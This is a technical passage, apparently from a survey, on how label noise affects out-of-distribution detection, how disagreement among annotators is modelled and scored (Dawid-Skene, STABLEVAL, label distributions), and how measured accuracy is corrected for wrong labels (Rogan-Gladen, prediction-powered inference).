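$A_{\text{wrong}}$ was almost unrelated to the classifier's accuracy. A better classifier makes fewer mistakes, so they count for less in the total, but the detector remains just as poor at telling them from unfamiliar inputs. This changes the meaning of earlier studies' finding that more accurate classifiers tend to support better detectors. One conclusion from that finding was that developers could improve detection by improving the classifier.

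The effect is worse at a practical threshold than the AUROC suggests. Developers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. If misclassified inputs have the same distribution of scores as unfamiliar ones, any threshold that flags a share *q* of the unfamiliar inputs also flags a share *q* of the mistakes. At 70% accuracy, mistakes are 30% of familiar inputs, so 0.3*q* cannot exceed the 5% of familiar inputs that the threshold flags. The detector then catches at most one unfamiliar input in six, however well it separates unfamiliar inputs from correctly classified ones.

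Hendrycks and Gimpel found the same overlap in text classification without adding label noise. They trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into 15 topics and then gave it posts on five others. Its average confidence was 53% for posts it misclassified and 65% for posts on the unfamiliar topics, so a threshold low enough to pass most mistakes would also pass many unfamiliar posts. For film reviews the order was reversed, with average confidence of 74% for mistakes and 63% for reviews from other sources. The amount of overlap therefore depends on the task.

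The choice of familiar inputs also affects published AUROC values. Hendrycks and Gimpel define familiar inputs in one passage as the test items that the classifier gets right, and in another as all test items. In the example above, the first definition gives an AUROC of 0.93 at any accuracy, while the second gives 0.80 at 70% accuracy. Results from different papers can be compared only if the papers use the same definition.

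### Detectors on noise-robust classifiers

Many training methods limit the harm that wrong labels do to accuracy, but they don't always help a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, applied the same detectors to classifiers from seven such methods. Their main score, energy, combines the classifier's raw outputs before they become probabilities. On CIFAR-100 with 50% uniform noise, six of the methods reached similar accuracies, between 74.6% and 79.3%. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.76 for detecting pictures from very different collections, and from 0.48 to 0.77 for pictures from the similar CIFAR-10.

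Human labeling errors produced similar gaps between accuracy and AUROC. On the majority-vote labels of CIFAR-10N, the RRL method reached 95.4% accuracy but an AUROC of only 0.64, while L2B had 89.8% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.91. On a web-scraped collection of food pictures, however, RRL was best on both measures. Across all the results, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was about 0.71, so high accuracy is a fairly good sign of high AUROC on average but doesn't guarantee it for any particular method. Most of the results come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

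Mao and colleagues also compared classifiers trained on clean and noisy labels to test whether misclassified pictures are simply hard to recognise. For one method, noise lowered $A_{\text{wrong}}$ from about 0.71 to about 0.50, even though the classifier made fewer mistakes. Hard pictures alone can't explain that drop, so the noisy labels must have changed where its mistakes fall.

Mistakes below the median confidence had an $A_{\text{wrong}}$ between 0.2 and 0.5, and those above it had values between 0.5 and 0.9. Some of this difference follows from the method, since energy and confidence are computed from the same outputs. But values well below 0.5 mean that when a familiar picture was misclassified with low confidence, the detector often rated it as more unfamiliar than a picture from another collection.

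Both follow-up studies propose a remedy. Mao and colleagues generate artificial features near the class boundaries and train the network to give them different energy scores from trusted training items. On CIFAR-10 with artificial label noise, this raised one noise-robust method's AUROC for detecting very different pictures by 0.02 to 0.06, with no loss of accuracy. It helped less consistently with pictures from similar collections.

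Al Azad and Ibrahim's method, NOODLE, combines a correction that estimates the transition matrix during training with a penalty on the features. The penalty pushes the features of each batch towards a small number of shared directions, roughly one per class. The table below shows the share of unfamiliar pictures that a detector accepts as familiar when it accepts 95% of familiar ones, so lower is better.

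| Method, trained on CIFAR-10 | Correct labels | 10% uniform noise | 30% | 50% | 40% human errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 56% | 60% | 63% | 76% | 60% |
| Mahalanobis | 47% | 55% | 54% | 56% | 54% |
| Nearest training items | 21% | 34% | 36% | 50% | 32% |
| Nearest items, with transition-matrix correction | 18% | 19% | 24% | 31% | 36% |
| NOODLE | 14% | 13% | 20% | 27% | 28% |

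With uniform noise, the transition-matrix correction alone did much better than the uncorrected detectors, and the new penalty added four to five points. With the noisiest human labels, the correction did slightly worse than no correction, probably because it assumes a single transition matrix, which doesn't fit human errors on CIFAR-10. NOODLE still did best there, but it beat the next-best method by only about three points. The researchers also tried several versions of NOODLE and put the best one in their main results, which favors NOODLE in the comparison.

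In the table, human errors in 40% of labels did no more harm to the three uncorrected scores than uniform errors in 30%, which supports the earlier finding about kinds of noise. Stability is also a poor reason to choose a detector. The Mahalanobis score hardly changed between 10% and 50% noise, but it missed more than half of the unfamiliar pictures throughout that range.

### Which items to fit a detector on

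Two studies appear to conflict on how to prepare a detector. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) recommends removing the training items that the classifier gets wrong. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that a large noisy training set often works better than a small clean one.

A monitor called Outside-the-Box records the smallest and largest value of every feature for each class in the training set, and flags any input that falls outside these ranges. Guérin and colleagues fitted it once on all training items and once on only those whose predicted class matched the label. They tested both versions in 54 situations, with new classes, altered pictures and deliberate attacks. Removing the misclassified items gave a small but consistent gain, raising the average share of wrong predictions that the monitor caught from 75% to 77%. Precision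 fell slightly but still rounded to 68%.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues fitted six detectors that use class labels on either the full training set with its noisy labels or the clean validation set (50,000 and 1,000 images, respectively, for CIFAR). The noisy training set was better for the Mahalanobis scores, even when more than 30% of its labels were wrong. The clean set was slightly better for GRAM, and the choice made no difference for one detector.

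The results differ mainly because the detectors summarise the training set differently. If the items of a class lie between −3.5 and 3.5 but one misfiled item lies at 6, a monitor based on the range accepts everything up to 6. In a class of 5,000 items, that item moves the average by only about 0.001. In one case, Guérin and colleagues' classifier got 127 of 50,000 training items wrong. Removing so few items can matter for a monitor based on the range, but would hardly change one based on averages.

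For the Mahalanobis score, a small sample can do more harm than wrong labels. ResNet18 has 512 features in its last internal layer, and their covariance matrix has more than 130,000 distinct entries, too many to estimate well from a thousand pictures. A SafeML reference for a single feature doesn't need this matrix, so a trusted sample of a few hundred items per class can be large enough for SafeML but too small for the Mahalanobis score. GRAM also relies on ranges and was the only detector that did better with clean labels, which is consistent with this explanation.

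The network had trained on the noisy items but not on the clean ones, so its features for the two groups may differ for that reason alone, which complicates the comparison between noisy and clean labels. The two studies also measured success differently. Guérin and colleagues counted the wrong predictions caught, while Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how often familiar inputs ranked above unfamiliar ones.

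The advice can be combined, at least for some detectors. OpenMax, one of the six, computes its class averages only from items whose predicted class matches their label, and it worked better with the noisy training set than with the clean one. How many wrong labels this filter removes depends on when training stopped. In the earlier MNIST experiment with 40% wrong labels, it would have removed nearly all of them at epoch 5 but almost none at epoch 200, after the network had memorised them.

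### Whether a detector should flag likely mistakes

A detector's AUROC falls when it ranks a misclassified familiar input as less familiar than an unfamiliar one. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues question whether this penalty is right for safety, since the user is better off without a prediction for either input. Guérin and colleagues, like Ferreira and colleagues, would judge monitors by the wrong predictions they catch.

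They argue, in part, that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. As they brightened CIFAR-10 test pictures, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. A detector that flagged every picture as unfamiliar after the first increase in brightness would discard about four correct predictions for each wrong one.

They also simulated a perfect OOD detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and no familiar one. Even when the unfamiliar inputs came from entirely new classes, so that every prediction on them was wrong, the detector missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most tests. It could miss a far larger share in ordinary use, where unfamiliar inputs are usually rarer. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the classifier is 95% accurate on the rest. It makes 495 errors on the familiar inputs and 100 on the unfamiliar ones, and the detector catches only those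 100.

A detector that can't distinguish mistakes from unfamiliar inputs would do better at this job. If it flags 80% of both, it catches 476 of the 595 errors. All 476 alarms are useful to a developer who passes every flagged input to a person. But if the developer wants to know whether a new kind of input has appeared, 396 of them are false alarms, because those inputs are familiar. A hospital that counts flagged X-rays to detect a new disease could mistake a run of difficult but familiar cases for an outbreak.

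OOD detectors also miss some classification errors. Mao and colleagues found that most confident mistakes on CIFAR-10 involved inputs that looked familiar, so a detector would not flag them. Systematic label errors can produce such mistakes. A classifier that has learned to label letters as memos will do so confidently, and a detector fitted to the same labels has no basis for flagging them.

Label noise also makes it less reliable to judge a detector by the errors it catches. Researchers need the correct label to know whether a prediction was wrong, whereas they can tell without a label that a picture of a house number doesn't belong in CIFAR-10. If half of the apparent errors are correct predictions, as in the example in the previous section, a detector that correctly doesn't flag them would seem to miss half of the errors. Once people have checked the apparent errors, researchers can report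 $A_{\text{right}}$, $A_{\text{wrong}}$ and the share of errors caught separately.

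## Scoring models when annotators disagree

When several people label each item, developers usually take the majority label and score the model against it. This discards who cast each vote and how close the vote was, so a label that won 2–1 counts as much as a unanimous one.

Suppose two classes, A and B, are equally common, and three annotators label an item independently, each with an 80% chance of being right. They answer A, A and B. If the true label is A, these answers have a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128. If it is B, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032. The probability that A is right is therefore

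$$\frac{0.128}{0.128+0.032}=0.8$$

Majority vote gives full credit to a model that answers A and none to a model that answers B. Scoring by expected credit gives them 0.8 and 0.2. If all three annotators had answered A, the expected credits would be 0.985 and 0.015.

Expected credit still limits how high a good model can score. The majority label of these annotators is wrong on 10.4% of items, so a perfect model scores 89.6% against it. The perfect model's average expected credit is even lower, at 83.1%. When the true label is B and the votes are A, A and B, it answers B and gets only 0.2, because the calculation doesn't use the model's own answer as evidence. A model that repeats the majority label gets an average of 89.6%, which is its true accuracy.

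Expected credit is more useful for comparing models. It gives less weight to split votes, so a developer needs about 5% fewer items to distinguish two similar models whose errors are independent of the annotators' errors. The reduction is larger if some annotators are much better than others and the developer knows which ones.

### The Dawid-Skene model

Developers rarely know how reliable each annotator is. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates the annotators' reliability and the true labels together, from the votes alone. It gives each annotator a confusion table, which is a transition matrix for that person's answers alone. The estimation alternates between labels and tables:

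1. Take the majority label of each item as a first guess at the true label.
2. Use these guesses to estimate the class shares and fill in each annotator's table.
3. Use the shares and tables to calculate the probability of each true label for every item.
4. Re-estimate the shares and tables, counting each item in proportion to those probabilities.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results stop changing.

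In step 3, the probability that an item belongs to class *c* is

$$p_c=\frac{\pi_c\prod_r A^{(r)}_{c,y_r}}{\sum_{c'}\pi_{c'}\prod_r A^{(r)}_{c',y_r}}$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of class *c*, $y_r$ is the answer of annotator *r*, and $A^{(r)}$ is that annotator's table. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60%. If the good annotator answers B and the others answer A, then with equally common classes the products are 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018 for A and 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.152 for B. The method gives B a probability of 89%, although A won the vote.

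In step 4, each item counts towards a label in proportion to its probability of having that label. If three items have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 of being A, they count as two A items. An annotator who answered A, A and B counts as correct on 1.7 of those two (0.9 + 0.8), or 85%. In practice, the estimate needs many more than three items.

A full table also captures habits that a single accuracy figure would hide. A cautious annotator might apply the label "spam" to half of all spam but only 1% of ordinary messages. A "spam" label from this person multiplies the odds that a message is spam by 50, while an "ordinary" label only roughly doubles the odds that it is ordinary.

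The method can work without known answers because accurate annotators agree with others more often. Take two classes and annotators who are equally accurate on both. If annotators 1 and 2 have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and err independently, their agreement rate $s_{12}$ satisfies

$$2s_{12}-1=(2a_1-1)(2a_2-1)$$

Three annotators give three such equations. If annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%, then accuracies of 90%, 80% and 70% solve the equations. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% fit equally well, but starting from the majority vote leads the method towards the solution in which most annotators are usually right.

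### When annotators share a mistake

Dawid and Skene's model assumes that every item has one true label and that, given this label, the annotators err independently. The second assumption fails if, for example, two annotators learned the task from the same faulty instructions.

Suppose annotators 2 and 3 always give identical answers and are right 80% of the time, while annotator 1 works independently and is right 90% of the time. Annotator 1 agrees with each of the others on 74% of items, and they agree with each other on 100%. Solving the same equations gives an estimated accuracy of 74% for annotator 1 and 100% for the other two, so the method ranks the best annotator last. Collecting more items doesn't help, because the agreement rates stay the same.

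Annotators can also make the same mistakes without any common training, because some items are hard. A table that depends only on the true class treats a blurred truck like a clear one, so it overestimates how strongly the annotators' agreement supports the blurred truck's label. If every annotator makes the same mistake, only outside evidence, such as a trusted sample, can reveal it.

### Stability of rankings in STABLEVAL

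People who rate AI systems' answers also disagree, and a different group of raters might rank the systems differently. *STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Dawid-Skene approach to this problem. It assumes that each answer has an unknown quality level, such as incorrect, partly correct or correct, and estimates the levels and the raters' tables by the same alternating steps. It also adds a little smoothing to steady the estimates for raters with few labels.

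The version of Dawid-Skene used for comparison assigns each answer its most probable correctness level, while STABLEVAL keeps the probabilities of all levels. If an answer is correct with probability 0.7, partly correct with probability 0.2 and incorrect with probability 0.1, and a partly correct answer is worth half a point, STABLEVAL gives it a credit of 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.8. A system's score is the average credit of its answers.

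The researchers define ranking stability as the average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the ranking from all raters and the ranking from a random subset of them. A stable ranking can still be wrong, because a method that returned the same order whatever the ratings were would be perfectly stable.

For real data, they report how much a system's rank varies across subsets of raters. The table gives the average standard deviation of the ranks, so lower is more stable:

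| Dataset | Systems | Raters | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, preferences between chatbot answers | 6 | 65 | 0.259 | 0.223 | 0.197 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations with chatbots | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries | 2 | 169 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MSLR, summaries of medical research | 6 | 2 | 0.503 | 0.503 | 0.587 |

STABLEVAL was the most stable method only on MT-Bench, where the raters were unanimous on just 16.6% of answers. It reduced the variation in rank by about a quarter compared with majority vote, and Dawid-Skene alone achieved more than half of that reduction. With all the raters, the three methods ranked the six systems in the same order. ConvAbuse and QAGS are weak tests because each compares only two systems, which can be ranked in only two ways. MSLR has 39 answers and two raters, too few to estimate either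 rater's reliability well.

Bonagiri and colleagues also argue mathematically that majority vote is unstable whenever a single vote decides at least one item, but their proof holds only if the systems' scores are also close. Majority vote was perfectly stable on ConvAbuse and QAGS, which is consistent with this extra condition.

In simulations, where the true quality was known, STABLEVAL and Dawid-Skene were equally stable. Their stability scores were 0.989 to 0.992, compared with 0.985 to 0.988 for majority vote. Dawid-Skene estimated the systems' scores most accurately. When 40% of the simulated raters were adversarial, the typical error was 5.9 points for Dawid-Skene, 7.4 for STABLEVAL and 9.2 for majority vote. With only three labels per answer, STABLEVAL's error was 7.6 points, worse than majority vote's 6.9.

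Part of STABLEVAL's error probably comes from using one set of class shares for all systems. Suppose one system is right on 90% of its answers and another on 30%, each supplies half of the answers, and three raters are each right 80% of the time. Across both systems, 60% of answers are correct, so the method starts by giving every answer a 60% chance of being correct, which is too low for the strong system and too high for the weak one. Expected credit then averages 80% for the strong system and 40% for the weak one, while majority vote gives 82% and 34%. Both methods rank the systems correctly, but expected credit narrows the 60-point gap to about 39 points, while majority vote narrows it only to 48.

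The assumption of one true level also fits MT-Bench poorly. Its raters chose which of two answers they preferred, and the researchers converted wins, ties and losses into correct, partly correct and incorrect. When two raters' tastes differ, the model counts at least one of them as wrong. Its estimates of a rater's "accuracy" therefore partly measure how conventional that rater's taste is.

### A distribution in place of a single label

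Dermatologists who diagnose a skin condition from photographs often disagree because the pictures don't contain enough information. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this inherent uncertainty from annotation uncertainty, which comes from an unreliable labelling process. More or better annotators can reduce annotation uncertainty but not inherent uncertainty.

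Stutz and colleagues describe each case by a list of probabilities λ, one for each possible condition. A few opinions don't determine λ exactly, so they use a statistical model to draw many plausible versions of it. They then check how often the model's answer matches the most probable condition. For *N* cases, the uncertainty-adjusted accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}P\bigl(f(x_i)=\arg\max_j\lambda_{ij}\,\big|\,b_i\bigr)$$

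where $f(x_i)$ is the model's answer for case *i* and $b_i$ stands for the annotators' opinions. If the model gives a list of conditions, the calculation checks whether the list contains the most probable one.

The result depends on how much the researchers trust the annotators. In one of their two models, a parameter γ controls how tightly the draws of λ cluster around the observed opinions. If two of three annotators choose A and one chooses B, A is the more probable label in 75% of draws with γ = 3 and in 97% with γ = 30. The researchers don't know the right value of γ, so they report results for a range.

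They applied the method to a dataset with 419 skin conditions. Each dermatologist had ranked the conditions that might explain a case. Earlier evaluations had combined these rankings by giving a condition 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and had used the condition with the most points as the label.

In one case, six dermatologists were divided mainly between hemangioma, a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous cancer. Hemangioma scored slightly higher. One classifier's three suggestions included hemangioma but not melanoma, and another's included both. The standard method gives both classifiers full credit. Under two statistical models, the adjusted accuracy was 0.70 and 0.52 for the list without melanoma, and 1.00 and 0.99 for the list with both conditions.

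Across the whole dataset, the standard method typically overstated accuracy, and the overstatement grew as trust in the annotators fell. At a medium level of trust, at least a quarter of cases had no clear leading condition, and a classifier's accuracy varied by up to four percentage points between the most and least favourable draws. That range measures uncertainty about the score, not the gap between the standard and adjusted figures. Two classifiers that score four points apart may still differ in accuracy, because a draw that lowers one score may also lower the other.

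Adjusted accuracy still ignores some inherent uncertainty. If 600 of 1,000 dermatologists chose A and 400 chose B, A would almost certainly be the most probable label, so A would get full credit and B none, just as under majority vote. Stutz and colleagues therefore checked whether a classifier's top two or three suggestions exactly matched the two or three most probable conditions. Scores were much lower on this stricter test, and the ranking of the four classifiers changed.

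The uncertainty also affects subgroup results, such as the accuracy on high-risk cases that developers often report. Many cases had some evidence for more than one risk level, so it was unclear which ones were high-risk. The researchers discussed the most uncertain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive pictures and only a little to mistakes. These discussions were informal, so they are limited evidence about the rest of the dataset.

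### Scoring against the full spread of answers

When enough annotators label each item, developers can compare the model's probabilities with the proportion of annotators who chose each label, instead of using a single label. CIFAR-10H, which Peterson and colleagues published in 2019, provides about 50 human labels for each image in the CIFAR-10 test set. Stutz and colleagues found only 178 images for which the leading label was less than 99% certain. They report this as roughly 0.2% of the test set, but 178 of 10,000 images is 1.8%.

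One common score is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. If $p_j$ is the share of people who chose class *j* and $q_j$ is the model's probability for it, the divergence is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_j p_j\ln\frac{p_j}{q_j}$$

It is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they move apart. Suppose 30 of 50 people label a blurred picture "cat" and 20 label it "dog":

| Model's probabilities | Answer | Correct by majority vote? | Divergence |
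|---|---|---|---|
| 60% cat, 40% dog | Cat | Yes | 0 |
| 95% cat, 5% dog | Cat | Yes | 0.56 |
| 45% cat, 55% dog | Dog | No | 0.05 |

The model that answers "dog" scores much better on divergence than the one that is 95% sure of "cat", although majority vote counts only "cat" as correct. Preferring the first model is reasonable if a person will read the probabilities, but less reasonable if the system acts on its top answer.

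Labeling mistakes distort the divergence because it counts every answer as a real opinion. Suppose 49 people label a clear picture "cat" and one clicks "dog" by accident. A model that correctly gives "cat" a probability of 99.99% gets a divergence of 0.09, which is worse than that of the model that called the blurred picture a dog.

The score is also unreliable with few annotators per item, because their answers can differ by chance from those of people in general. If 60% of people would answer "cat", a model that gave "cat" a probability of exactly 60% would have an average divergence of about 0.01 from the answers of 50 people, but about 0.21 from the answers of three.

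Another option is to check whether a model is least certain on the items annotators disagree on most. Gala describes this comparison as a rank correlation between the model's uncertainty and the spread of the human labels, and cites a 2024 benchmark in which no method estimated that spread very accurately. Language-processing researchers have also organised competitions on disagreement, including *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023), Learning With Disagreements.

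### Separating stable views from slips

*The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons against scoring models on raw proportions of answers. The proportions include annotators' slips, and many systems must make a single decision, such as whether to remove a comment. A model could predict exactly that 55% of people find a comment toxic, and 45% would still disagree if the site removed it.

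Their method estimates each annotator's primary label, the answer that person would give most often if asked about the same item many times. It uses the slip rate, which is the probability that a recorded answer differs from the primary label. Datasets that ask some questions twice provide a direct estimate of this rate. The calculation is the same as for two annotators with independent errors, so contradictions on 18% of repeated questions imply a slip rate of 10%. For datasets without repeated questions, the researchers approximate the rate from patterns in the table of annotators' answers.

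Knowing the slip rate makes it possible to correct the proportions. If 58% of people label a comment "toxic" and everyone slips 10% of the time, then by the earlier two-class formula, "toxic" is the primary label of 60%. Scoring then compares the model's decision with each person's primary label, so removing this comment counts as right for 60% of people and wrong for 40%.

On a standard comment-toxicity task, the adjustment lowered the AUROC from 0.95 to 0.73. The AUROC here measures how well a classifier ranks toxic comments above harmless ones. The 0.73 is the score of a hypothetical classifier that predicts every combined label perfectly, so a real classifier would probably score lower. Gordon and colleagues found little change on traditional tasks such as object recognition, where people mostly agree.

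The method identifies only inconsistency, so a mistake that an annotator makes every time looks like a stable view. Annotators may also remember and repeat their earlier answers, which would make slips look rarer than they are.

### Whether disagreement is error or information

Dawid and Skene model disagreement as annotators' errors about a true label. Other researchers, often called perspectivists, treat it as information about the item or the annotators. According to *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), studies have found that keeping the disagreement can improve a model's performance and calibration and bring out minority views. Gala cites an earlier article, *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), which argues that more detailed instructions reduce disagreement without improving the labels, because they force annotators into choices they may not believe in.

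The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose ten people label each of 100 items. They are unanimous on 80 clear items and split 6–4 on 20 contested ones. Three models are scored in three ways:

| Model | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene expected credit | Average agreement with individuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the majority answer on every item | 100% | 99.8% | 92% |
| Gives the majority answer on the clear items and the minority answer on the contested ones | 80% | 80.2% | 88% |
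| Gives the majority answer on the contested items but is wrong on 10 clear ones | 90% | 89.8% | 82% |

Dawid-Skene hardly differs from majority vote here. Because the annotators agree on most items, the method estimates that each is about 92% accurate. If annotators that accurate erred independently, the majority label in a 6–4 split would be more than 99% likely to be correct. The method therefore treats a real division of opinion as random error.

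If the question has a right answer that the majority usually finds, such as which animal a picture shows, the second model is wrong on 20 items and should rank last. But if the question is whether a comment is offensive, the third model is worse, because it contradicts every annotator on ten comments, while the second only sides with the minority on comments that divide people. Average agreement then describes how people will receive the system's decisions, and no model can score above 92% on this measure.

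Hate speech is a clear case for keeping annotators' disagreement, and chatbot preferences are a similar one. Gordon and colleagues cite a collection of 24,000 tweets in which a majority of annotators marked 5% as hate speech, but all annotators agreed on that label for only 1.3%. They also cite a study in which giving annotators a definition of hate speech did little to improve agreement.

Diagnosis from photographs falls between these cases. The patient has a particular disease, which a biopsy might identify, so the diagnosis isn't a matter of taste even when only four out of ten dermatologists suspect melanoma. But the photograph may not settle the question, and a single label doesn't show this uncertainty. Keeping the spread of opinions as a measure of doubt, as Stutz and colleagues do, makes sense until a biopsy result is available to replace it.

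Scores also measure expertise less well when the reference answers are highly uncertain. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) argues that experts can score well only where the reference answers are fairly certain, and that elsewhere an expert may do no better than someone who labels at random. For example, if experts split evenly on a two-way question, one expert's answer matches another's half the time, as a coin toss would. A score of 60% on such questions is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison.

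*Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) leaves out one of three dermatologists at a time and compares that person with the models. It uses 78 of the 318 cases that all three dermatologists considered clear enough to grade. The dermatologists were less confident about these cases than about the 240 excluded ones, so the results apply to harder cases than usual.

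A model can score higher than individual experts in such comparisons without being more accurate. If 60% of experts would choose diagnosis A and 40% would choose B, two random experts agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. A model that always chooses A agrees with a random expert 60% of the time. It scores eight points higher because it predicts the most common opinion, which may not be the correct diagnosis.

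Users also seem to judge mistakes by how clear the item is. Papenmeier and colleagues showed 225 people the output of made-up classifiers, three of which were 73% accurate. Participants thought a classifier was more accurate when its mistakes fell on sentences that people find hard to classify. Reporting accuracy separately for clear and contested items would reflect this, which a single accuracy figure doesn't.

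Average agreement also depends on who the annotators are. Gordon and colleagues cite evidence that feminist activists, antiracism activists and amateurs label hate speech differently. A score based on crowd workers' labels therefore measures how often crowd workers would agree with the system, and it can be misleading for a site whose users have different views.

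## Correcting accuracy estimates for label error

A developer who knows how often the test labels are wrong can work backwards from measured accuracy to true accuracy. With two classes, and label errors that are independent of the model's, solving the earlier formula for *a* gives

$$a=\frac{m-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

If the measured accuracy is 93.2% and the label noise rate is 5%, the true accuracy is 98%. If the noise rate is really 4%, the true accuracy is 97%, so the correction depends on estimating the noise rate accurately.

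### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the general form of this correction in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let *p* be the share of people who test positive. The test's sensitivity $s_1$ is the share of infected people who test positive, and its specificity $s_0$ is the share of uninfected people who test negative. The estimated share of infected people is

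$$\hat\theta=\frac{p-(1-s_0)}{s_1+s_0-1}$$

This applies to accuracy if "infected" becomes "the model is right" and "tests positive" becomes "the model agrees with the label". Sensitivity and specificity are then both 1 − ε, which gives the two-class formula. The earlier estimate of the new spam share, based on a filter's flags, used the same equation.

Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. In a separate study, the same type of test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from zero to about 10%. Most of that uncertainty comes from having tested only 32 uninfected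 people. One more false positive among them would have made the estimate negative.

In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) name two main problems with the method. It often produces negative estimates, and users often treat the test's error rates as exact even though they are estimated from data.

### How the correction widens the interval

Dividing by 1 − 2ε also magnifies chance variation. With 1,000 test items, a measured accuracy of 93.2% has a 95% margin of ±1.6 points, which grows to ±1.7 points after correction with a noise rate of exactly 5%.

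The margin grows much more if the noise rate is itself an estimate. Suppose the developer gets it by checking *k* labels from a separate sample. Each point of error in ε moves the corrected accuracy by (2*a* − 1)/(1 − 2ε) points, or 1.07 points here. With *n* test items, the variance of the corrected accuracy is approximately

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}\left[\frac{m(1-m)}{n}+(2a-1)^2\,\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{k}\right]$$

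With 500 checks, the margin is ±2.7 points. Ten times as many test items would reduce it only to ±2.1, because adding test items doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from having only 500 checks.

These margins rely on a normal approximation, which can be poor for small samples or values near 0% or 100%. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* reports that Rogan and Gladen's interval performs badly for this reason. Later versions are more reliable because they add a few imaginary successes and failures to each count.

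### Where the noise rate comes from

Noisy labels alone are not enough to determine their noise rate. A 98% accurate model tested on labels that are 5% wrong agrees with them 93.2% of the time, and so does a 95% accurate model tested on labels that are 2% wrong, because swapping the model's error rate with the annotators' doesn't change how often they agree. If the errors are independent, the agreement rate only sets an upper limit on the noise rate. The limit here is 6.8%, since a higher rate would imply a model accuracy above 100%.

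The missing information has to come from outside the dataset or from further assumptions. Experts can check a random sample of labels. Double labelling and the Dawid-Skene method assume that annotators err independently, and confident learning relies on the classifier's probabilities. An audit that checks only suspicious items gives a lower bound on the noise rate, so the corrected accuracy will also be too low. For example, a model that scores 85% on ImageNet has a corrected accuracy of 90% using the 5.8% noise rate from the crowd workers' audit, but 97% using the 12% rate from the full audit.

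Even with the correct noise rate, the correction overestimates accuracy if the model shares the labels' errors. Larson and Leach judged about 10.5% of the RVL-CDIP labels to be wrong, and LayoutLLM scored 98.8% on that benchmark, so its corrected accuracy would be about 110%. The overestimate is obvious there because accuracy can't exceed 100%. A model that shares fewer of the labels' errors could get a corrected accuracy of 97%, which would look plausible but still be too high.

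When label errors depend on the item, a developer can correct each group of items separately. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a paper on faults that show up in the vibration of industrial machines, does this using a range of error rates for each group. It assumes that reviewers wrongly report a fault in 5% to 10% of normal recordings in the easy groups and 15% to 30% in a hard one. This gives a range of fault rates, which reflects the uncertainty in the reviewers' error rates better than a single figure would.

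### Prediction-powered inference

A developer can correct measured accuracy without assuming that the model's errors are independent of the label errors. This takes a trusted sample, which is a random set of test items whose labels experts have checked. Each item in the sample gets a noisy score, which is 1 if the model agrees with the observed label and 0 if not, and a checked score, which uses the checked label instead. The average noisy score minus the average checked score estimates how much label errors raise or lower measured accuracy, and the developer subtracts this estimate from the measured value.

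*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) extends this idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities. It uses a machine-learning system's predictions as the noisy scores. The method makes no assumptions about how the predictions arise, so labels from careless annotators can be used instead. For an average, it is the same as the "difference estimator" from survey sampling.

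Let $S_i$ be the noisy scores of *N* unchecked items, and let $S_j$ and $Z_j$ be the noisy and checked scores of *n* checked items. The estimate is

$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i-\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}(S_j-Z_j)$$

and its 95% interval is

$$\hat a\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{S-Z}^2}{n}}$$

where $\sigma_S^2$ is the variance of the noisy scores and $\sigma_{S-Z}^2$ is the variance of the differences.

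Suppose a model agrees with 7,700 of 10,000 noisy labels, or 77%. Experts check another 500 items. On 20 of them, the model was right but was marked wrong because the label was wrong. On five, it was marked right for matching a wrong label. The noisy score minus the expert score averages (5 − 20)/500, or −3 points, so the estimated accuracy is 80%. The differences have a variance of 0.049. Combined with the sampling error in the 77%, this gives a 95% margin of ±2.1 points. The expert labels on the 500 items alone would have given ±3.5 points.

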